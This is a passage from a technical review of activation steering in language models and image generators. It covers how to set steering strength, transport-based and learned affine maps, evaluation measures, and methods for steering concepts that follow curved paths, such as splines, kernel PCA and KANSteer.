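The edited images failed in ways a similarity score could miss. Editing bread towards Japanese cuisine produced sushi with a bread-like top, and a sandwich became a plate of bread with sushi on it. Chicken edited towards fast food became a chicken-shaped burger. Edits towards boiled or poached food often changed the surroundings and left the food as it was, and edits towards Asian cuisine tended to add chopsticks and side dishes. Tests on faces would rarely reveal these failures because a portrait usually has one subject.

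Zeng and colleagues show selected examples and do not count how often each failure occurs. They suggest that the denoiser's output may represent texture more than meaning, and that activations in the middle of the U-Net could work better. They also built the subspace from only one prompt per region, so "Japanese cuisine" may have represented little more than the sushi its prompt produced. Using several prompts for each region would test that explanation without changing the method.

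## Setting the strength and measuring the effect

Every steering method requires the user to choose a strength α, which means little without the length of the vector v. Doubling the length of v and halving α gives the same push, and the methods for computing v produce very different lengths. A Recursive Feature Machine returns a vector of length 1, while the length of a mean difference depends on the data. Braun steered Llama 2 with α = 1, and the colour vector in PaliGemma needed α above 75 to turn the answer red, but the push in PaliGemma was not necessarily 75 times as strong.

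The length of αv relative to the activation it joins is easier to compare. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, set

α = r‖ā‖,

where ‖ā‖ is the average length of the activations at that layer and v has length 1. They found that steering often needs an r of about 1 or more, so the added vector is at least as long as the activation itself. Even r is an imperfect scale, because a model responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others of the same length.

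If the push is too strong, the prompt has little effect on the output. Models such as Llama rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. If v is perpendicular to the state x and r times as long, adding v shrinks x's share of the rescaled state to 1/√(1 + r²) of its size without v, which is 71% for r = 1, 32% for r = 3 and 10% for r = 10. When r is large, the rescaled state is mostly v, so the model writes about the concept whatever the question was, and then starts to repeat itself. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a vector for scientific testing methods made Llama write "the determination of the method" repeatedly.

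Image generators fail in a similar order. First the style becomes a caricature, then the subject of the prompt disappears, and finally the picture becomes unrecognizable. Adding the vector to the starting noise also shifts the noise away from the statistics the denoiser was trained on.

### A strength between 0 and 1

In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) derive the steering scale from the activations. They apply their method, Activation Transport, to both language models and image generators, so the two can be compared directly.

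The method treats each coordinate of the activation separately. For one coordinate at one layer, n source sentences (toxic ones, for instance) give the values a_1, …, a_n, and n target sentences give b_1, …, b_n. The sentences are not pairs, so the method sorts both lists and matches the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. In one dimension, this is the cheapest way to move one set of values onto another, which is the problem that optimal transport studies. The method then fits a straight line through the matched values,

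T(a) = ωa + β,

choosing ω and β to minimise the sum of (b_i − ωa_i − β)². Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, where m_a and m_b are the two means. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives

ω = Σ(a_i − m_a)(b_i − m_b) / Σ(a_i − m_a)².

The denominator is the spread of the source values. The November 2024 version of the paper prints the target values there, which contradicts its own objective, so implementations need the formula above.

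Suppose the source values are 0, 2 and 4 and the target values are 5, 6 and 7. The means are 2 and 6, so ω = (2 + 0 + 2)/(4 + 0 + 4) = 0.5 and β = 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5. The map sends 0, 2 and 4 to 5, 6 and 7. With the misprinted denominator, ω would be 2 and the results would be 2, 6 and 10.

The strength λ then moves each value part of the way:

T_λ(a) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a).

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the source values have the mean and roughly the spread of the target values. At λ = 0.5, the three values in the example become 2.5, 4 and 5.5. The formula allows a λ above 1, but this is a bad idea because it can erase or reverse the differences between inputs. In the example, all three values become 10 at λ = 2, so the coordinate no longer carries any information about the input, and at λ = 3 their order reverses.

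Steering with a mean difference is the special case ω = 1. Then β = m_b − m_a, and

T_λ(a) = (1 − λ)a + λ(a + m_b − m_a) = a + λ(m_b − m_a),

which is the ordinary steering rule with λ in place of α. In the example, this adds 4 to every value and gives 4, 6 and 8 at full strength, with the right mean but twice the right spread. Rodríguez and colleagues describe the strength in earlier methods as unbounded and hard to interpret. For a mean difference at its natural length, though, α = 1 already has the same meaning as λ = 1, since it carries one average onto the other. A probe's weights have no such reference point.

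Steering at several layers complicates the scale again. A push at layer 1 changes the activations at layer 2, so a map fitted to the original layer 2 activations would correct a difference that the first push has already partly removed. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit the first layer's map, run the model with that map in place, fit the second, and so on through the layers. In Gemma 2 2B, this gave 0.56% toxic output, compared with 0.65% when all the maps were fitted at once, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. When removing a concept, they also leave values outside the range of the source examples unchanged, because the fitted line is a guess there.

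### One method in two kinds of model

To measure toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues gave each language model 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, then scored the continuations with a trained classifier and a second language model. To measure truthfulness, they used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. The probe column shows results for their version of Inference-Time Intervention, which steers along the direction of a linear classifier.

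| Model and measure | No steering | Probe direction | Mean shift | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B: toxic, by classifier | 4.17% | 0.74% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Gemma 2 2B: toxic, by judge | 13.42% | 5.36% | 4.10% | 4.14% |
| Gemma 2 2B: truthful answer chosen | 21.1% | 24.5% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B: toxic, by classifier | 5.80% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Llama 3 8B: toxic, by judge | 15.00% | 6.53% | 5.60% | 6.68% |
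| Llama 3 8B: truthful answer chosen | 25.5% | 30.1% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

The affine map lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. It was hardly better than the mean shift, even though it corrects the spread as well as the mean. Steering made the models more truthful, but even at best they got two-thirds of the TruthfulQA questions wrong.

The choice of strength separates the methods more clearly than the scores do.

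| Task | Best strength: probe direction | Mean shift | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Truthfulness, both models | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inducing a concept, Gemma 2 2B | about 5 | about 2.5 | about 1 |
| Image style, Stable Diffusion XL | 2 | – | 1 |
| Image style, FLUX.1 Schnell | 1 | – | 1 |

In the concept test, the source was 700 general sentences and the target was 700 sentences containing one of seven concepts. At λ ≈ 1, the judge gave a median probability of 0.87 that the affine map's output contained the concept. Above 1, the text quickly deteriorated and the concept became less common. The mean shift peaked at a different strength, so a user who has no time to search for the best strength would do better with the affine map.

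For images, the team steered the normalisation layers of a four-step version of Stable Diffusion XL and most of the residual layers of FLUX.1 Schnell. They used 2,048 captions as the source and the same captions with style tags as the target, for six styles such as anime, watercolour and cyberpunk. On 512 new captions, steering at full strength raised the share of Stable Diffusion XL pictures that CLIP classified as having the style from about 12% to about 95%, while the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. The probe direction could also control style, but at its best strength it tended to exaggerate the style and distort the subject.

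The other image test was concept negation. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when the prompt asks for a picture without one. The source prompts included a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla, and the target prompts did not. As λ rose, the elephant faded from an image of a plate of rice and beans. Activation Transport removed the unwanted concepts while keeping more of the picture than the probe direction, which had to be applied so strongly that it also removed the rest of the content.

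### What the map leaves out

Rodríguez and colleagues concede three limits. The map is linear, so it cannot handle a coordinate whose values form two separate clusters. It depends entirely on the sample sentences and how well they express the concept. It also treats the coordinates as independent. Suppose the source states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the target states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate takes the values 1 and −1 in both sets, so the fitted map has ω = 1 and β = 0 and changes nothing, although the sets have no state in common. The mean difference is also zero. Treating coordinates separately also ties the map to the axes in which the network happens to store its activations, because per-coordinate slopes, unlike a mean difference, do not rotate with the axes.

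A successor from the same group, LinEAS, keeps the affine maps but trains them together. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that fitting one layer at a time ignores each map's effect on later layers. Their loss sums the squared differences between the sorted steered values and the sorted target values over all layers and coordinates, and gradient descent adjusts every ω and β at once. An optional penalty on |ω − 1| and |β| leaves most coordinates unchanged. With this penalty, the method reduced toxicity more than the earlier methods while changing a hundredth or a thousandth as many coordinates.

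LinEAS cut toxicity in Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 5.5 after training on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. In Gemma and in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it matched or beat a baseline finetuned with rewards from the same classifier that scored the test. Activation Transport's 7.5-fold reduction in Gemma came from a separate experiment, so the two results are not directly comparable. Prompting, the best method in AxBench, did badly here. Asking for a non-toxic continuation even increased toxicity, possibly because these models had less training in following instructions.

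Neither method checks whether a given input needs steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a logistic regression at each layer that sets the strength from the current activation, and trains it jointly with the LinEAS maps. With the original loss alone, the learned strengths were all close to 1, because nothing in that loss favoured weaker steering. The method therefore also penalises departures from the original activations.

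### Bringing steered activations back

Luo and colleagues repair activations after steering, which may have pushed them too far. They use their Generative Latent Prior, a diffusion model trained on one billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of a Llama model processing web pages. These activations take the place of the clean images used to train an image generator.

The repair starts by adding αv as usual and standardising the result. The program then mixes the steered activation half and half with Gaussian noise, runs the denoiser from that noise level down to zero over 20 sampling times, and restores the original scale. The noise hides small irregularities, and the denoiser replaces them with values typical of real activations, while a large displacement along v should survive. More noise allows a bigger correction but erases more of what the activation contained.

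The team tested the repair on 500 sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 8B, on three personality traits in its instruction-tuned version, and on positive sentiment. In each case they varied the strength and plotted the judge's score for the concept against its score for fluency. The repaired activations gave a better combination of the two scores, especially when r was 1 or more. In one comparison for an "evil" persona, a strength of 3 with the repair gave the same fluency as a strength of 2 without it.

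That shared fluency score was 34 out of 100, so both sets of answers read badly. The experiments in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* show a milder trade-off, although its conference summary describes more precise steering "without the usual tradeoff in writing quality". Passing unsteered activations through the repair also raised the loss of Llama 8B by 0.05 and that of the instruction-tuned version by 0.09, so the repair makes little sense for gentle steering. It is also slow, because the prior for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times for each steered token, which takes roughly eight times as much computation as the language model itself.

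Luo and colleagues note that the prior is also limited because it handles each token separately, works at one layer, and receives only the noisy version of the activation it repairs. Larger priors with more training gave better steering, so some of these results may improve with scale.

### Why a steady push can cause a sudden change

Even at safe strengths, the output may barely respond at first and then change all at once. This is what one should expect if steering shifts the log-odds of the concept by a constant amount per unit of strength:

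log(p/(1 − p)) = kα + b.

Here p is the probability that the output shows the concept, b is the model's starting inclination, and k is the effect of one unit of strength. Solving for p gives a logistic curve,

p = 1/(1 + exp(−kα − b)).

Suppose each increase of 3 in the strength multiplies the odds by 19, and the odds are even at a strength of 6. The response is then as follows.

| Strength | Odds | Probability |
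|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 361 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 361 to 1 | 99.7% |

The push grows steadily with strength, but the first three units raise how often the concept appears by less than 5 percentage points, and the next three raise it by 45. A model that always picks its most likely answer would change more abruptly, never showing the concept just below a strength of 6 and always showing it just above.

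Adding αv at the last layer changes the log-odds between two answers in exact proportion to α, because the log-odds are the difference between the answers' logits, and each logit changes in proportion to α. When αv is added at an earlier layer, this proportionality is an assumption about the layers that follow and needs testing.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, ran that test with mean-difference vectors, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, using sets of 1,000 questions for each of five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They varied the steering strength and also put up to 128 example answers from the persona in the prompt. Their account treats the examples as evidence for the persona and steering as a change in how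 likely the model considers it beforehand, and the two add up:

log(p/(1 − p)) = kα + b + γN^c,

where N is the number of examples, and the fitted exponent c makes each further example count for less. Predictions from this formula for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

The response followed the curve for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, but not outside those ranges. The formula also describes averages better than individual answers, and the study covers only yes-or-no concepts and one way of computing vectors. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

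Because the two influences add up, the threshold depends on the prompt. A strength that seems harmless in a short test can make the model adopt the persona in a long conversation that already pushes it in that direction. Bigelow and colleagues predicted the number of examples at which the model would adopt the persona, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual values.

A sudden change therefore does not show that the concept follows a curve. FLUX images that hold one attribute and then jump to another, for example, could in principle have either cause. Several checks help to tell them apart:

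- Plot the log-odds against α instead of the probability. A logistic response becomes a straight line.
- Look at individual outputs near the threshold. A probability of 50% should mean that half the outputs fully show a yes-or-no concept, not that every output half shows it.
- For an ordered concept such as age, repeat the sweep with much smaller steps. If the middle ages appear in a narrow band of strengths, the response is steep but the straight path does pass through them. If they never appear, the path probably misses them.
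- Record the states of real middle-aged examples and measure their off-line ratio. If adding the off-line part to the halfway point produces middle-aged faces that no strength along v could, the concept is curved.

The last check provides the strongest evidence because it changes the path itself. The others depend on the score used to measure the output, which can have thresholds of its own. For example, CLIP usually multiplies its similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities. If the difference between two similarities rises by 0.06, from −0.03 to 0.03, the probability moves from 5% to 95%.

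### Measuring text

Steered text needs at least two scores, one for the concept and one for everything else, because nonsense can get a good concept score. LinEAS tested mean-difference vectors and a trained alternative called ReFT on toxicity. It rejected their low toxicity scores because both methods had badly damaged the models, and random sentences also score low on toxicity.

Concept scores depend heavily on which model assigns them, so a claim about how much steering helped needs to name the scorer. In the experiment with Activation Transport on Gemma, toxicity fell 7.5-fold as scored by the classifier but only 3.2-fold as scored by the judge model, on the same kind of output.

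Fluency is often measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p per token, where p is the probability a model assigns to the token. Predictable text has low perplexity. Rodríguez and colleagues measure the steered model's perplexity on fixed Wikipedia sentences to check whether steering has damaged its general predictions, and a separate model's perplexity on the steered output to check whether the new text is plausible. The second measure can miss repetition, because a sentence repeated twenty times is very predictable. A judge model would detect the repetition, but its scores are also biased toward certain styles.

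Task accuracy can catch damage that neither score shows. In the same team's experiments, using activations from only the last token gave less toxic text than averaging them over all tokens (0.47% compared with 0.70%). But it reduced MMLU accuracy from 53.1% to 48.5%, while averaging reduced it only to 51.9%. MMLU tests the choice between four answers, so a model's prose can also get worse without lowering its score.

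Every method can trade fluency for more of the concept, so comparing two methods at one strength each is not very informative. It is fairer to vary the strength for both and compare concept scores at equal fluency, as Luo and colleagues do. The prompts used to choose the strength should also differ from those used for the final score, or the method with more settings to try will have an advantage.

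### Measuring images

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP classification | The picture with "a picture of [the concept]" and a neutral phrase | An exaggerated style or a lost subject |
| CLIP score | The picture with its original prompt | Visual faults that do not affect the subject |
| FID | The statistics of two sets of pictures | Individual failures, and which concept changed |
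| Perceptual distance | Two pictures, by how different they look | What the difference consists of |

FID works on features that a recognition network computes for each picture. If the two sets have means μ_1 and μ_2 and covariances Σ_1 and Σ_2, then

FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1Σ_2)^½).

The score should be computed against real pictures of the target. Steering is supposed to change the pictures, so a comparison with unsteered ones would penalize successful steering. The score also depends on sample size, because even two samples from the same source differ a little. Luo and colleagues used the same formula on Llama 8B activations and got 2.60 when they compared real activations with other real ones, so their prior's score of 5.93 should be judged against 2.60 rather than zero.

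*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses most of these measures and shows how they can complement each other. It looks for the variations a generator already produces for one prompt. The method generates many pictures of, say, a cat, takes two of them, and adds noise to one. It then computes how to change the embedding of the word "cat" so that the denoiser's estimate of the clean picture moves towards the other picture. After 10,000 such comparisons, principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder extracts the main directions of change, which the user can add to the word's embedding.

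Adding these directions changed images more than adding random vectors of the same length. For cats, the average change was 0.230 on DreamSim, a measure of perceptual distance, compared with 0.068 for a random vector. But a larger distance could come from a new background instead of a new kind of cat, so a vision-language model also rated each kind of change from 1 to 5. For the autoencoder's directions, changes in the intended attribute scored 4.79, while changes in composition, background and style each scored about 1.6 or less.

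When the researchers increased the steering strength from 1 to 100 for the word "monster", variety rose and agreement with the prompt fell. Both changed smoothly, and the method did not break down at any point, so the scores did not determine which strength to use. Strengths below 10 had little effect. The researchers used 40 for most concepts and 60 for "person", and describe these values as reasonable rather than optimal.

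Skierś and colleagues' test of CLIP is directly relevant to claims about curved concepts. They moved Stable Diffusion XL's text embedding in a straight line from "person" to "old person" while keeping the starting noise fixed. The pictures changed smoothly, but their CLIP vectors did not follow a straight line. Across 700 such paths between different concepts, the direct distance from start to end was only 17% of the path's length, and consecutive steps had an average cosine of −0.47. They conclude that CLIP organises pictures differently from the generator, so equal steps in one need not be equal in the other.

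The cosine between consecutive steps suggests that much of the departure is jitter. On a smooth curve with small steps, each step points almost the same way as the one before, so the cosine is close to 1. Suppose each picture's CLIP vector is a slowly moving point plus an independent random error with variance s² in each coordinate. When the errors are much larger than the movement, each step is roughly the difference between two errors and has variance 2s². Consecutive steps share one error with opposite signs, so their covariance is −s² and their cosine is −s²/(2s²), or −0.5, which is close to the measured value. Jitter would also explain part of the low ratio of distance to path length, because each extra zigzag step lengthens the path but adds little to the distance.

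One could separate the jitter from a real bend by generating pictures from many starting noises at each strength and averaging their CLIP vectors, which cancels most of the random error. If the averaged path still bends, one could repeat the measurement with a different image encoder and with people's estimates of age, because a bend that appears only in CLIP comes from CLIP rather than the generator.

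## Concepts that follow a curved path

CLIP can make a straight path look bent, so evidence for a curved concept should come from the model's own activations. Language models provide the clearest cases. Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that do not reduce to separate one-dimensional ones (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year.

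To test whether models use these circles or only produce them as a by-product, the team studied sums that wrap around, such as counting two days on from Saturday. They found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to work out the answer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's intervention as removing the model's own representation and writing the circle in directly.

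### Counting characters on a curve

A second case involves a quantity with many more values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives only tokens, not the layout, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains, infer the limit from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

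The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, and in the first three the counts trace a curve resembling a helix. A linear regression on the residual stream still accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count. This is possible because a helix's height rises steadily, so a linear probe can recover the count from height alone. But a straight line between two points one full turn apart runs up one side of the helix, while the state for the halfway count lies on the opposite side.

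Two interventions tested whether the model uses this curve. Erasing its main dimensions hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the second test, the line was 42 characters long with a limit of 50, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Gurnee and colleagues changed the count with

x' = x − μ_42 + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average activation at count c. They did this at the last two tokens in three early layers. Making the change within the six dimensions alone was enough to alter the model's decision about the line break.

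This is the ordinary steering rule with the vector μ_c − μ_42, so it can steer a curved concept if the starting value and the target are both known. But the vector that turns 42 into 52 may not turn 90 into 100, so each pair of values needs its own vector.

The curve also helps the model compute how much space remains on a line. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so that the dot product of a point on each is large when the remaining space falls in a certain range. On a circle, the dot product of two points depends only on the angle between them, so a rotation can make it peak at any chosen difference. If the counts lay on one line through the origin, the dot product would grow with the counts, whatever their difference.

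### Steering along a spline

Wurgaft and colleagues turned curves like these into a steering method. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The method has five steps:

1. Record the residual stream after layer 28 at the last token of each question, and reduce it to 64 principal components.
2. Average the states of all questions with the same answer. This gives one centroid for each day, for example.
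3. Give each centroid a position u. For letters and ages, u is the place in the sequence; for days and months, it is the angle around the loop.
4. Fit a cubic spline s(u), a smooth curve that passes through every centroid. For days and months, the curve closes on itself.
5. To steer from u_0 to u_1, move steadily in u and replace the 64 components with the matching point on the curve, s((1 − t)u_0 + tu_1), as t goes from 0 to 1.

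For comparison, straight steering used the states (1 − t)h_0 + th_1 between the two centroids h_0 and h_1. The researchers took 50 points along each path and averaged the model's outputs over 16 questions. Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along straight lines, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

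To measure how unusual these outputs were, they fitted another curve through the model's ordinary answer distributions. The distance from a steered distribution p to a distribution q on that curve is

D(p, q) = −log Σ_i √(p_i q_i),

which is 0 when the two are identical. They took the nearest q for each point and added up the 50 distances. The table also shows how well distances between activations, measured in a straight line or along the spline, match distances between the model's outputs.

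| Concept | Total distance: straight | Total distance: spline | Match with outputs: straight | Match with outputs: spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

The spline reduced the total distance by a factor of 2.8 on average, but the straight path's total varied a lot between concepts. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday has a distance of about 0.35 from the nearest ordinary answer. Three such outputs would account for the whole total for days if the other 47 had no distance at all. For ages, the distance averaged 0.27 per point, so the straight path produced unusual outputs over much of its length.

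The comparison also favours the spline for a reason unrelated to curvature. Straight steering replaced all 4,096 numbers in the state, while the spline changed only 64 components and kept the rest of what the model had computed for that question. A fairer baseline would follow a straight line within the same 64 components.

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a sequence of ordinary outputs and searching for activations that would produce them. They searched 32 dimensions of the same subspace and did not aim for the spline. The resulting paths still followed the spline better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for days, and 0.47 compared with 0.24 for ages. This is good evidence that the curve affects the model's answers, though the fit for ages is loose.

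The method also works for surfaces. The researchers assigned 25 unrelated words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk over the grid as its prompt. After fitting a smooth surface to the activations, they could move the model's position along a row while hardly changing the column, or the reverse.

In all these tasks, the concept's values have a known order, and the answer names the value directly. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested abstract concepts such as refusal or sycophancy. For those, someone would first have to find out what the positions along the curve are.

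### Curving the path with a kernel

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, avoid the need for ordered values. Their method starts from the usual two sets of examples, with and without the concept, and uses kernel principal component analysis. This amounts to ordinary principal component analysis on a longer list of features, which includes products of the activation's coordinates. The kernel that defines those features is

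k(x, y) = (x · y + γ)^p,

with p equal to 2 or 3. For p = 2, the features include squares such as x_1² and products such as x_1x_2. The method then takes a straight step among these features, which can become a curved step in the original space. If a feature is x_1², for example, raising it from 1 to 2 moves x_1 by 0.41, while raising it from 4 to 5 moves x_1 by only 0.24.

Let φ(x) be the kernel coordinates of a state, and let ẑ be the unit vector from the average coordinates of one class to those of the other. For each new token, Curveball steering does the following:

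1. It computes φ(x) and maps it back to an activation. The map back, φ⁻¹, is approximate, so some of x is missing from the result.
2. It stores the missing part, r = x − φ⁻¹(φ(x)).
3. It takes the step, maps back again and restores the missing part: x' = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αẑ) + r.

Raval and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5 mini. For the first four concepts in the table, the score is the rise in the probability of choosing the matching answer, in percentage points. For the last four, the score is the rise in a judge model's rating of the trait, out of 100. Corrigibility means willingness to accept correction from people.

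| Concept | Phi: straight | Phi: Curveball | Llama: straight | Llama: Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |

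The paper's abstract claims a consistent advantage for Curveball steering. In the table, Curveball steering wins ten of the sixteen comparisons, ties one and loses five. It loses by almost 60 points on rudeness in Llama.

The straight baseline for Phi is also suspicious because it raised the ratings for all four traits by at least 61 points but hardly changed any of the multiple-choice answers. It may have been too weak for the multiple-choice tests, because the same α gives pushes of different lengths in the kernel coordinates and the original space. The scores also measure only the concept, not how much each method damaged the text.

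Raval and colleagues offer separate evidence that the activation space is curved. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into short codes, then compared the straight distance between pairs of codes with the length of the shortest path between them, measured in the activation space. The ratio of path length to straight distance often differed from 1, and they reject linearity on that basis. But the two distances use different units. If the decoder doubled every length, the ratio would be 2 everywhere, even in a flat space.

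A test on artificial data is more informative because the researchers set the curvature. They placed two classes on patches of a sphere and steered from one to the other. The two methods performed alike on large spheres, where the patches were nearly flat. On small spheres, straight steering pushed points far off the surface, while Curveball kept them closer to it. Curveball can therefore help when a concept is curved, though the results for Llama suggest that not every concept is.

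They also looked for regions that need different directions. They grouped Llama's activations for the corrigibility data into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each one. These local vectors differed from the overall vector and formed groups of their own. Some difference is inevitable, because a cluster unusually far to one side will get a vector that points back from that side. The single straight vector also worked better for corrigibility in Llama. Testing the local vectors would show whether the differences matter.

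### KANSteer

Butt and colleagues make the strongest case that concepts follow curved paths in image generators. For each concept, they wrote prompts for five ordered attributes. For example, hair could be straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly or coily, and a man's age could be preteen, teenage, young adult, middle-aged or elderly. They generated all five pictures from the same starting noise and changed only the attribute in the prompt. This kept much of the layout and background the same, so the differences between the activations come mostly from the prompt.

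When they removed everything that block 18 of FLUX.1 adds to the image patches, the pictures no longer showed the attribute in the prompt, which supports their choice of that block for steering. They fitted their curve to the block's additions, leaving out the 1% of patches with the longest vectors. A few of these vectors were more than a hundred times the typical length and would have dominated the fit, but removing them from the generator's computation did not visibly change the picture.

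Their method, KANSteer, fits a curve with two learned functions. The encoder e turns an activation into one number, its position along the concept, and the decoder γ turns a position back into a point in activation space. Both are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build their outputs from adjustable one-variable curves. For each pair of attributes i and j, training makes the predicted displacement match the real one by minimising

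‖γ(e(x_j)) − γ(e(x_i)) − (x_j − x_i)‖²,

with a penalty if the positions come out in the wrong order. To steer, KANSteer finds the current position, moves it by α, and adds the resulting displacement:

x' = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

If γ is a straight line traversed at a constant rate, γ(z) = c + zw, then the displacement is αw for every state x, which is ordinary steering. Otherwise, the displacement can depend on x.

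The next table compares KANSteer with a fixed direction. Directional CLIP is the cosine between the changes in the CLIP vectors of the picture and the prompt. FID compares the steered pictures with pictures generated directly from the attribute prompts. Unexplained variance is the share of the real displacements that each method does not reproduce. FLUX.1-schnell is designed for one to four sampling steps, while FLUX.1-dev uses 50 here.

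| Model | Directional CLIP: line, curve | FID: line, curve | Unexplained variance: line, curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.108, 0.170 | 47.9, 28.6 | 0.619, 0.467 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.086, 0.149 | 38.2, 28.3 | 0.491, 0.453 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.053, 0.110 | 46.7, 33.8 | 0.544, 0.481 |

Butt and colleagues fitted the curve on one-step activations and used it unchanged in the other two settings, and the pictures improved on average in all three. In the published examples, their curved method, KANSteer, takes hair through wavy to curly and a face through middle age, whereas the fixed direction skips most of the intermediate stages. Butt and colleagues single out human age on FLUX.1-dev as the clearest case. For a middle-aged man, directional CLIP was 0.137 with the fixed direction and 0.241 with the curve, and the curve also changed the picture much less overall.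 For a neutral face, halfway between sobbing and laughing, one-step FLUX.1-schnell scored slightly below zero with the fixed direction and 0.093 with the curve. The fixed direction did better in some cases, such as a tree in autumn, where it scored 0.155 and the curve scored 0.098.

The reconstruction of the activations improved less. On FLUX.1-dev, the curve reproduced 52% of the variance in the displacements, compared with 46% for the line, so even the curve missed nearly half of what the prompts changed. One reason may be that the same curve is used for every patch, from the hair to the plain background.

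### How strong is the evidence for curves in FLUX?

The claim is based on the off-line ratio, the fraction of an attribute's displacement that lies off the line between the endpoints. Butt and colleagues found ratios above 0.4 for every intermediate attribute and typically above 0.7. They conclude that at most 30% of the displacement lies along the line.

That figure depends on whether the ratio compares lengths or squared lengths, and their description is ambiguous. They call it a residual norm, which suggests lengths, but they correct it for noise by subtracting "energy", which suggests squares. A ratio of 0.7 leaves 30% of the squared displacement along the line if it compares squared lengths, and 51% if it compares lengths. "At best" is wrong in either case, because a ratio of 0.4 leaves 60% or 84% along the line. The deviation is still large under both readings, and too few samples cannot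 explain it because the ratio is corrected for noise.

The choice of words might make a straight path look curved. Each prompt fixes the subject, clothing and background, but "teenage" and "elderly" can still change a man's build or posture as well as his age. Suppose the five ages lie on a straight line, one unit apart, and each word also adds a side effect of length 2 in a direction of its own. The third of the five ages then has an off-line ratio of 0.71, as a ratio of lengths. Generating more pictures does not remove this error, because the word has the same side effect every time.

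A path can also bend because several straight concepts change one after another. Between summer and deep winter, a tree's leaves first change colour and fall, and then snow appears. If leaves and snow each have a straight direction, the path bends where the leaves stop changing and the snow starts. A user who wanted snow on a green tree would do better with the two separate directions than with a single curve for the seasons.

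Repeating the measurement with several phrasings would separate these explanations. The bend probably comes from how the model represents age if "middle-aged", "in his forties" and "halfway through his career" all move the activation off the line in the same direction, and from the wording if they move it in different directions.

Butt and colleagues also measured how far the learned curves depart from straight lines. They fitted a straight line to each decoder's output as a function of position and counted the remaining variance as non-linear. Over the full range of attributes, this share was 25% for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression. The most curved concepts fall between 10% and 25%, which seems hard to reconcile with off-line ratios of 0.7.

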